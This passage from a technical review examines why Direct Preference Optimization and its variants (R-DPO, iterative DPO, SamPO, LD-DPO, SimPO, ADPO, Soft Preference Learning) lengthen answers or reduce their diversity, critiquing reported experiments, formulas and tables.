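$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

Here $r$ is still the reward behind people's choices, including any liking for length. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model cancels $Z(x)$ as before and leaves a new loss, which later work calls R-DPO:

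$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The answers in the data are fixed, so training cannot change the length term, and the plus sign does not reward longer answers. When the chosen answer is longer, the term accounts for part of the annotator's choice, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the starting weight is 0.73.

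With the penalty, the models' answers were still slightly longer than the SFT model's, but much closer to them in length than standard DPO's answers were. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the data. At the same beta, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, most of the length that the penalty removed probably added little to the answers' quality.

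The largest reported gains come from comparing models with the same average answer length. Models trained with a small beta and a length penalty wrote answers about as long as those of standard DPO with beta at 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The penalty accounts for only part of the gain, because the smaller beta also let these models move further from the reference model. Still, the comparison shows that a model can learn a lot from preferences without writing much longer answers.

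In the two-epoch run, the penalised model improved steadily. It finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Anyone repeating these experiments will have trouble choosing $\alpha$, because Park and colleagues report different values in different places:

| Experiment | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of answer lengths | 0.01 | 0.05 |
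| Win rate against length | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Implicit reward against length | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Two-epoch run | 0.1 | – |

The values of 0.2 and 0.5 are probably misprints for 0.02 and 0.05. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and beta at 0.1, each extra token would divide an answer's optimal probability by about 150. The 0.1 may be a similar slip. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies: the smallest beta in the design is 0.05, but a passage on the results mentions 0.01, and two different versions of GPT-4 are named as the judge.

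Park and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments used one model size and two fairly small datasets, and that the penalty can't prevent other kinds of exploitation. In an additional experiment, they trained Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. DPO raised the average length only from 252 to 276, so the doubling doesn't apply to every model and dataset. The penalty brought the average down to 269.

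The penalty also doesn't show why DPO lengthens answers, because it would shorten them whether the extra length came from the labels, a faulty implicit reward or the form of the loss.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

Standard DPO uses a fixed dataset. In iterative DPO, the developer trains the model, samples new pairs from it, labels them and trains again. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* that iterative DPO can make answers much longer.

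The training run started with OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and its first round used existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. In each later round, the latest model served as the reference model and wrote two answers to every prompt, and a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one.

On AlpacaEval, the original model's answers averaged 1,376 characters. The average rose to about 2,060 after the first round of training and about 5,600 after the third, nearly three times GPT-4's average. Training for extra epochs on the first round's data did not significantly improve the win rate.

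One overly long answer explains why the moon is visible during the day. It gives six numbered reasons, one of them lunar eclipses, and claims that a full moon is almost as bright as the sun. After a paragraph beginning "In summary", it adds another about pollution and cloud cover.

Adding the length penalty from the second round onwards, with $\alpha$ at 0.02, kept the average at 2,045 characters after three rounds. The two versions rank differently depending on the measure:

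| | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds with penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% |

The version with very long answers has the highest ordinary win rate, but the penalised version has the highest length-controlled win rate. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, one round of DPO did better than three rounds with or without the penalty, so the additional training did not help on every benchmark. Language models judged the answers for all of these scores.

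Resetting the reference model helps explain why the length kept growing. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the previous policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After $k$ rounds the result is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

After $k$ rounds, the policy is the one that a single round would reach with beta divided by $k$. Three rounds at 0.1 therefore act like one round at about 0.033, and a preference for length compounds even though the developer never changes beta.

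Iterative DPO also brings back two parts of RLHF that ordinary DPO removes, a separate reward model and answers sampled from the policy during training. The reward model can score long answers too highly, and the next round can reinforce them. The growth from 2,060 to 5,600 characters therefore can't be attributed to DPO's classification loss alone. Park and colleagues' result is more informative about the effect of that loss, because their models trained only on fixed data.

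### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Excess length is one form of the over-optimisation that researchers first studied in RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the data used to train a second reward model. The researchers then optimised a policy against the second model's scores and tracked the policy's gold score as they did so.

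Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC, three related methods that skip the separate reward model. SLiC stops pushing two answers apart once the margin between them is large enough. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

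As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell. A curve that Gao and colleagues had devised for RLHF fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With looser KL limits, models often did best after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse. The smallest model got worse soonest, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods.

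Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the win rate still rose and then fell, so excess length is only part of what goes wrong. The penalised model did better once they corrected for length, but worse than standard DPO when both stayed close to the reference model.

They attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains answers that appear in no preference pair, the same weakness that allows likelihood displacement. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not that it caused the decline in the Pythia models.

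Developers can easily miss the decline because neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the chosen answer was strongly related to the win rate.

These results weaken the idea that over-optimisation comes only from reinforcement learning's search for high scores, because DPO has no such search and its quality still followed a similar curve.

### Evidence from newer models

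*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged about 10,000 pairs of answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators who expressed a preference chose the longer answer 73% of the time.

With beta at 0.1, DPO lengthened the average answer of Qwen2.5-0.5B by 33%, from 289 tokens to 385, and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 22%, from 310 to 378. The increase for Phi-2 was 9%. The figures after DPO are averages over three training runs, which differed by only a few tokens. These measurements may understate the full effect because the reference models had already learned to imitate the answers that most annotators chose, and because the team cut off all answers at 512 tokens.

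Ferrara and colleagues also tested R-DPO. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, it removed 77% of the increase in length in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one, but it overcorrected. The policy's implicit reward predicted annotators' choices less well when the two answers differed greatly in length than when their lengths were similar. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens and used more Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, than under standard DPO, so penalizing one feature can push a model towards another.

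Their own method uses a separate parameter to model the annotators' shared preference for longer answers, and it removed about half of the increase in length. But they prove that no one can tell from the labels how much of that preference is bias and how much reflects better answers. Someone has to choose that split, just as someone has to choose $\alpha$ in R-DPO.

Annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured length, but DPO raised the share of the smaller model's answers that used Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. The strength of a preference in the labels therefore doesn't by itself predict how much a model will change.

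Changing only the preference labels can change how long a model's answers are after DPO. *Delta learning* trains a model on pairs of answers from two weaker models, one better than the other. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labels the pairs in two ways, either preferring the larger model's answer or using GPT-4o as a judge. DPO on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favoured longer answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that if one of the two models consistently writes longer answers, length becomes a "trivial shortcut" for telling chosen answers from rejected ones.

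A model can also lose the ability to stop. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes models that had too much training with a variant of DPO. They gave their answer near the start and then repeated an explanatory sentence until they reached the length limit. One 1,741-word response included the same sentence 23 times. The paper attributes this to the length extrapolation that Park and colleagues described.

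Preference data does not always favour longer answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the answer lengths in two datasets used to train versions of Llama-3-8B. In UltraFeedback, the chosen answers averaged 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235. In the other, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote all the answers and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The chosen answers were slightly shorter on average, at 357 tokens against 366 for the rejected ones.

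The approximation above overestimates how much Phi-2's answers lengthened when it was trained on UltraFeedback. With the beta of 0.1 used in that run, the dataset's gap of 34 tokens should have added about 340 tokens to the average answer, but the increase was only 24. The approximation describes the optimal policy, and one epoch of training may have stopped well short of it.

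## Changing the loss to test whether the formula causes the length

The length penalty in R-DPO left open whether the labels or DPO's own formula makes answers long. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) accept that preference data tends to favour longer answers, but argue that DPO adds a bias of its own because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Several groups have changed how the loss counts tokens, and their results partly test this claim.

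### The token-sum argument

Written out token by token, the implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose every token has a log-ratio of 0.01. A 200-token answer then has a total log-ratio of 2.0 and a 100-token answer has 1.0, although neither is better per token. According to Lu and colleagues, DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. They expect the overestimated pairs to contribute more to the updates, so the model learns from long chosen answers and neglects short ones.

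But the weight in the DPO gradient has the opposite effect, because it shrinks as the margin grows. With beta at 0.1, the pair in this example has a weight of 0.475 if annotators chose the longer answer and 0.525 if they chose the shorter one. A longer answer adds more token-level terms to the gradient whether annotators chose it or rejected it. At the first step, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so swapping all the labels would exactly reverse the update. Any initial push towards length must therefore come from the data.

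The example also assumes that the log-ratios are positive. They are negative on average for text that the reference model generates, and likelihood displacement can make them negative even for chosen answers. At −0.01 per token, the two totals become −2.0 and −1.0, so the longer answer has the lower implicit reward, and pairs with a longer chosen answer now get the larger weight. The sum could then encourage length, though not for the reason that Lu and colleagues give.

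The sum over tokens measures a real shift in the policy. If the log-ratios are 2.0 for the longer answer and 1.0 for the shorter one, the odds of the longer answer against the shorter have risen by a factor of 2.7. If people like both answers equally, this shift increases the DPO loss and training corrects it. A loss that averaged over tokens would give both answers the same score and leave the shift in place.

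The objective can lengthen answers even when the labels favour neither long nor short ones. Suppose the reference model picks each word from two equally likely options, one of which adds a small amount to the reward while the other subtracts the same amount. Long and short answers then have the same average reward, but the rewards of long answers vary more. The optimal policy multiplies probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which gives the most weight to the answers with the highest rewards. If that policy uses the higher-reward option 60% of the time, the odds of a 200-word answer against a 100-word one rise by a factor of about 7.7.

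Real rewards don't add up word by word, so the example exaggerates the effect. Even so, the earlier prediction that answers lengthen only where people prefer longer ones is an approximation. RLHF has the same optimal policy, so this effect wouldn't be unique to DPO.

### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, SamPO, makes the two sums equally long. If the chosen answer has $T_w$ tokens and the rejected one $T_l$, SamPO draws $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$ tokens at random from each and adds up only their log-ratios:

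$$\Delta_{\mathrm{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the two samples, each of size $T_m$. In the example with 0.01 per token, SamPO would use 100 of the longer answer's 200 tokens, and both answers would total 1.0. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

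To demonstrate the bias, the team extracted two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained the SFT version of Tulu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. The model scored 49.69 before preference training.

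| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 51.97 | 52.81 |

DPO seriously damaged the model when the chosen answers were shorter than the rejected ones, and SamPO prevented this. Both methods used the same pairs, so the way the loss counts tokens clearly matters. However, training with SamPO on these pairs left the model's benchmark scores almost no better than before training.

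About two-thirds of DPO's fall came from one benchmark, IFEval, where accuracy dropped from 37% to 6%. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as "write in more than 400 words". A model that had learned to give very short answers would fail many of them. That may explain the drop, but it is a guess, because Lu and colleagues report only accuracy for these runs, not answer length. If the guess is right, DPO learned from the labels to give short answers, which is hard to reconcile with a strong built-in preference for long ones.

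They do report length for Tulu 2 models trained on all of UltraFeedback, measured on the AlpacaEval questions:

| Training | Average tokens | Share of DPO's increase removed | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 262 | – | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 | – | 15.0% |
| SamPO | 339 | 30% | 17.6% |
| DPO with log-ratios averaged over tokens | 283 | 81% | 14.5% |
| DPO plus imitation of the chosen answers | 308 | 58% | 13.5% |
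| R-DPO | 250 | 111% | 13.4% |

SamPO cut the increase in length by 30%. If unequal token counts were the main cause of the long answers, equalising them should have cut it by more. The averaged version also removes the advantage of having more tokens, by dividing each sum by the answer's length and then multiplying by the mean length of the two answers, but it cut the increase by 81%. The two corrections therefore give very different estimates of the size of the same supposed bias.

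The version that adds imitation leaves DPO's token sum unchanged but also trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers. It removed more of the increase in length than SamPO did. Shorter answers after a change to the loss therefore don't by themselves show that the token sum caused the increase.

Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on the two datasets that Park and colleagues had used. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with beta at 0.05, answers averaged 250 tokens with DPO and 113 with SamPO. The true gap could be larger, because the team cut off answers at 256 tokens and most of the DPO model's answers must have come close to that limit. On the Reddit summaries, with beta at 0.5, removing the supposed bias towards length made the summaries longer, with an average of 70 tokens for SamPO and 54 for DPO.

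SamPO often improved quality, whether it made answers longer or shorter. Its win rate against the SFT model was higher than DPO's on both datasets. In a separate test with a 72-billion-parameter model, human annotators accepted 78% of the SamPO model's answers and 72% of the DPO model's. These gains are a good reason to use SamPO, but they do little to explain why DPO's answers are long.

### The Llama 3 exception

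When Lu and colleagues ran DPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average answer length went from 421 to 422 tokens. They used the same preference pairs, loss and beta as in the Tulu 2 run, where answers grew by 42%. So neither the token sum nor the labels can be enough to lengthen answers.

Lu and colleagues attribute the stability to the starting model. Meta had already trained Llama 3 with SFT, RLHF and DPO, whereas the Tulu 2 model had only had SFT. Llama 3 may already have learned any preference for length in the labels from its earlier preference training, and its answers were much longer to begin with. But its learning rate was also lower, at 0.0000004 compared with 0.000001 for Tulu 2, which may explain part of the difference.

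The exception may not be a stable property of Llama 3. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the same model on UltraFeedback with the same beta, and its average answer to the AlpacaEval questions grew from 326 to 393 tokens. Before training, its answers were already almost 100 tokens shorter on average than Lu and colleagues measured, so the two teams must have prompted the model, sampled its answers or counted tokens differently. Liu and colleagues also used a slightly higher learning rate and, based on the reported batch sizes, about 1,900 updates, compared with 1,400 for Lu and colleagues.

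They tested three model families, each in an SFT version and in a chat version that had already had preference training.

| Starting model | Tokens before | After DPO | After SamPO | Share of DPO's increase removed by SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, SFT | 220 | 266 | 259 | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 484 | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 167 | 235 | 200 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 368 | 37% |
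| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 173 | 204 | 187 | 55% |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 399 | 59% |

These results only weakly support the idea that earlier preference training protects a model against longer answers. Answers from the two Llama chat models grew by a smaller percentage than those from their SFT counterparts, 8% against 21% for Llama 2 and 21% against 41% for Llama 3. But in tokens, answers from the two Llama 3 models grew by almost the same amount, and answers from the Qwen2 chat model grew twice as much as those from the Qwen2 SFT model.

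DPO didn't lengthen answers on every test. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, it shortened the Qwen2 chat model's answers from 359 tokens to 321.

Lu and colleagues also ran SamPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct for one epoch with several values of beta. Answers averaged 424 tokens with beta at 0.5, 420 at 0.1 and 317 at 0.01. Park and colleagues had found the opposite with standard DPO on Pythia, where a smaller beta gave longer answers. The reversal could mean that the preference labels favour shorter answers from Llama 3 once token counts no longer matter. It could also be a quirk of the model, since there is no matching series of DPO runs on Llama 3 to rule that out.

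### Discounting the extra tokens

Liu and colleagues offer their own account of why DPO is sensitive to length. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that the sizes of the two derivatives have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

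Longer answers have far smaller probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token answer is about $10^{30}$ times as likely as a 200-token one. Under the formula, the derivative for a 200-token chosen answer is then about $10^{30}$ times as large as the derivative for a 100-token rejected answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the chosen answer is longer, DPO mainly raises its probability. When the chosen answer is shorter, they argue, DPO mainly lowers the probability of the long rejected answer, which doesn't necessarily make the short one more likely.

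The algebra is correct, but training adjusts the network's parameters, not the probabilities. A small change in the parameters alters an answer's probability in proportion to that probability, so the huge ratio cancels. This leaves the gradient given earlier, in which the two answers' log-probabilities have equal and opposite weights. The paper's heatmaps have a similar weakness because they plot the policy's raw log-probabilities, whereas the DPO loss first subtracts those of the reference model.

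The method itself, LD-DPO, doesn't depend on this argument. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer, $l_p$, and discounts the rest of the longer answer by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l_p} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i=l_p+1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha$ at 0 the loss excludes all tokens beyond the shorter answer's length. In the example with 0.01 per token, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 for both the policy and the reference model would cut the longer answer's total from 2.0 to 1.5.

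LD-DPO controlled length more tightly than SamPO. All six models gave slightly shorter answers than they had before preference training, and their length-controlled win rates were the highest of any method tested. The comparison favours LD-DPO somewhat, because the team tried ten values of $\alpha$ but reported only one setting for each of the other methods.

On the Llama 3 chat model, answers got shorter as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and changed little below that. Quality was best at 0.5. Liu and colleagues infer that the later part of a long answer contains information about what people prefer, so discarding it entirely is a mistake. The best $\alpha$ was 0.3 for the Llama 2 chat model and 0.6 for Qwen2. They take this to mean that more capable models are less sensitive to length, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

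This success doesn't show that the token sum caused the long answers. The longer answer's extra tokens are where the model continued past the point where the shorter answer stopped, and LD-DPO reduces how much the model learns from them. It therefore weakens any preference for length in the labels along with any bias in the formula.

One result is harder to explain by the labels alone. Liu and colleagues also discounted the extra tokens in only one of the two answers:

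| Llama 3 8B, chat | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 326 |
| DPO | 393 |
| Discount on chosen answers only | 352 |
| Discount on rejected answers only | 351 |
| Discount on both | 308 |

Answers became 42 tokens shorter when the extra tokens in long rejected answers were discounted. They should have become longer, because a long rejected answer should teach the model to write less, and the discount weakens that effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the discount redirects training towards the shorter chosen answer. Another possibility is that DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including the marker that ends it, making the model less likely to stop. This effect of the loss wouldn't depend on which answer is longer, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

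### Averaging over tokens

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which Meng and others proposed in 2024, replaces the sum with an average and also drops the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, the lead that the chosen answer should have over the rejected one. Averaging over tokens matters much more without a reference model. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the log-probability of a 100-token answer is −69 and that of a 200-token answer is −139, so a plain sum would strongly favor the shorter answer. The average per token is −0.69 for both.

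SimPO changes three parts of DPO at once, so it is a poor test of any one of them. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, SimPO's answers to the AlpacaEval questions were shorter than DPO's for all six models, but still longer than the starting model's. The token sum can't explain the remaining growth because SimPO doesn't use one.

Averaging can also shorten answers far too much. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the average answer was only 15 tokens long. In one case, the model wrote just "Sure!" where the preferred reply in the data was "I'll give you the links." GPT-4 preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so the win rate did not show that the answers had become too short. On the Reddit summaries, SimPO averaged 32 tokens and sometimes wrote ungrammatical fragments, and its win rate was 33%.

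A likely reason is that dividing by length gives tokens in short answers more influence. Each token in a 10-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 100-token answer, including the marker that ends the answer. SimPO therefore trains the model strongly toward stopping early when short answers are chosen and equally strongly against it when they are rejected, so the result depends on the balance between the two. This may be why the method's behavior varies so much between datasets.

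SimPO's results also depend on its settings. On Tulu 2, Lu and colleagues found that SimPO cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 41% to 30%, and that the model's length-controlled win rate fell below the SFT model's. On Llama 3, with a larger target margin, SimPO shortened answers from 421 tokens to 375 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23% to 31%.

### Comparing answers piece by piece

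Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the sum but move it. DPO adds up all the log-ratios and then applies the logistic function once to the difference between the two answers. Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) applies it at every position and adds up the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x, y_{w,<i})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}\right)\right]$$

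The many small log-ratios in a long answer can no longer add up to one large margin. The answers in a pair rarely have the same number of tokens, so the main version splits each answer into 256 segments and compares matching segments.

If the large margins of long answers caused DPO's verbosity, models trained with ADPO should write less than those trained with DPO. In tests of four models on two sets of mathematics problems, they wrote more in six of the eight comparisons. Most of the differences were small, but on the harder set Gemma 3 12B's average output more than doubled, from 895 to 2,192, while its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Oi and colleagues suggest that feedback at every step encourages the model to spell out its reasoning.

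The same change to cDPO, a variant that adjusts the penalty on individual tokens in wrong solutions, shortened the output in seven of the eight comparisons. Moving the sum therefore has no consistent effect on length. These measurements all come from mathematics, where a longer answer often contains more working, so they may not apply to chat.

### Separating the formula from the labels

The clearest test would be to train a model with ordinary DPO on pairs in which length doesn't predict which answer was chosen. If its answers still became longer, a bias toward length in the labels couldn't be the reason. Singhal and colleagues balanced preference data this way for PPO's reward model. Lu and colleagues came close with their two subsets, but each subset has an extreme length bias of its own, and the benchmark scores don't show whether the answers became longer.

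SamPO is the next best evidence because it keeps the data, the starting model and nearly all of the loss unchanged. On the AlpacaEval questions, it removed 9% to 59% of the length increase across the seven models whose answers DPO lengthened. Even these figures may overstate the formula's share, because when SamPO drops half the tokens of a longer answer, it also drops half of the model's training on when to keep writing, which weakens the labels' influence on length. The longer Reddit summaries are evidence against any simple version of the token-sum argument.

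R-DPO, LD-DPO and the addition of imitation show only that developers can control length, and the same is true of changing the prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* introduced LIFT-DPO, which Liu and colleagues describe as a way to reduce length bias in the training data by enhancing the prompts. When a prompt states how long the answer should be, length becomes part of the task, and the answer that meets the request can be labelled as the better one. A model trained this way could learn to write briefly on demand and still write too much when nobody specifies a length.

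## Training experiments on diversity and blandness

As in the experiments on length, researchers change the training method, the KL penalty or the choice of preference pairs. They then sample many answers and check how much the answers differ. Most of these experiments measure output diversity rather than blandness.

### A PPO result often credited to DPO

Later papers often cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that preference training reduces variety. Its experiment compared three ways of summarising Reddit posts, all starting from LLaMA 7B, an open pre-trained model: an SFT model, the same model after RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, which takes 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. None of the models was trained with DPO.

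They measured variety within a prompt by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and variety across prompts by comparing one summary of each post. They used adjusted distinct n-grams for wording, embeddings for meaning, and a classifier that checks whether sentences from different summaries contradict each other.

The PPO model's summaries of a single post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though they did not contradict each other much less often. The PPO model's summaries were also less varied across posts, but the gap was much smaller.

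Best-of-16 helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning, because it uses the reward model without further training. Across posts, its summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's, or more so, so the reward model alone can't explain PPO's loss of variety. However, best-of-16 can't move far from the SFT model, since its KL divergence is at most $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8. If PPO moved further, that distance could explain the difference in variety just as well as the algorithm could.

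The result also depends on the task. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity in initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, and that the longer answers from PPO models distorted the comparison.

In the PPO runs, diversity among responses to the same prompt fell when the coefficient on the KL penalty was raised. The formula for the optimal policy predicts the opposite, since a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The runs therefore may not have reached that optimum.

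Later papers have overstated these findings. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites both Kirk and colleagues and Padmakumar and He (2024) as reporting that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity relative to the base model. But Kirk and colleagues used PPO, not DPO, and compared it with SFT, not the base model. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Padmakumar and He studied essays that people wrote with help from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with PPO. Slocum and colleagues also cite both studies for the claim that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity. DPO may well do this, but showing it requires evidence from models trained with DPO.

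### Giving entropy its own weight

To test their claim that the KL penalty costs variety, Slocum and colleagues trained models with Soft Preference Learning (SPL), their alternative that gives entropy its own coefficient, $\alpha$. They used a version of the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

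When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this loss is ordinary DPO. A larger $\alpha$ lets the policy reach the same margin with a smaller difference between the two answers' probabilities. The best policy under this loss is DPO's best policy with each answer's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled so the probabilities add to one.

In the earlier example of a 60/40 preference with beta at 0.1, doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduces the preferred answer's share from 98% to 88%.

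Slocum and colleagues call the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ a global temperature. Ordinary temperature, which developers can change when they sample from a finished model, acts on one token at a time. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more common, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. Global temperature flattens the distribution over whole answers without changing their ranking by likelihood.

In their chat experiment, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on the Helpful and Harmless comparisons for 5,000 steps. They kept beta at 0.1 and varied the global temperature from 1, which is equivalent to DPO, to 11. For comparison, they sampled from the DPO model at different ordinary temperatures and with several techniques that exclude very unlikely tokens.

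They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, for nine comparisons. One diversity measure used embeddings, and the other two were GPT-4o mini's ratings of disagreement and variety of content in groups of four answers. The quality measures were the Arena-Hard benchmark, a reward model's scores and closeness to the reference model. SPL offered a better trade-off than ordinary temperature in all nine comparisons, and beat every sampling technique in six. Quality still fell at high enough global temperatures, but the answers never became mostly nonsense.

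Because the data, starting model and beta were the same throughout, these runs show that a developer can control diversity through the weight on entropy. They are weaker evidence that the KL penalty caused the loss of diversity, because an entropy bonus would make answers more varied whatever had made them uniform. The comparison also begins with the DPO model, so it doesn't show how much variety DPO removed.

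Another of their experiments does include the model from before DPO. It measured calibration, which is how closely the probability a model gives its answers matches how often they are right. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, DPO made an SFT version of Mistral-7B significantly less well calibrated. With a higher global temperature, SPL models became better calibrated than the SFT model while remaining about as accurate as the DPO model. This supports the theory that DPO with a low beta concentrates probability too heavily, although choosing between four letters is a very different task from writing an answer.

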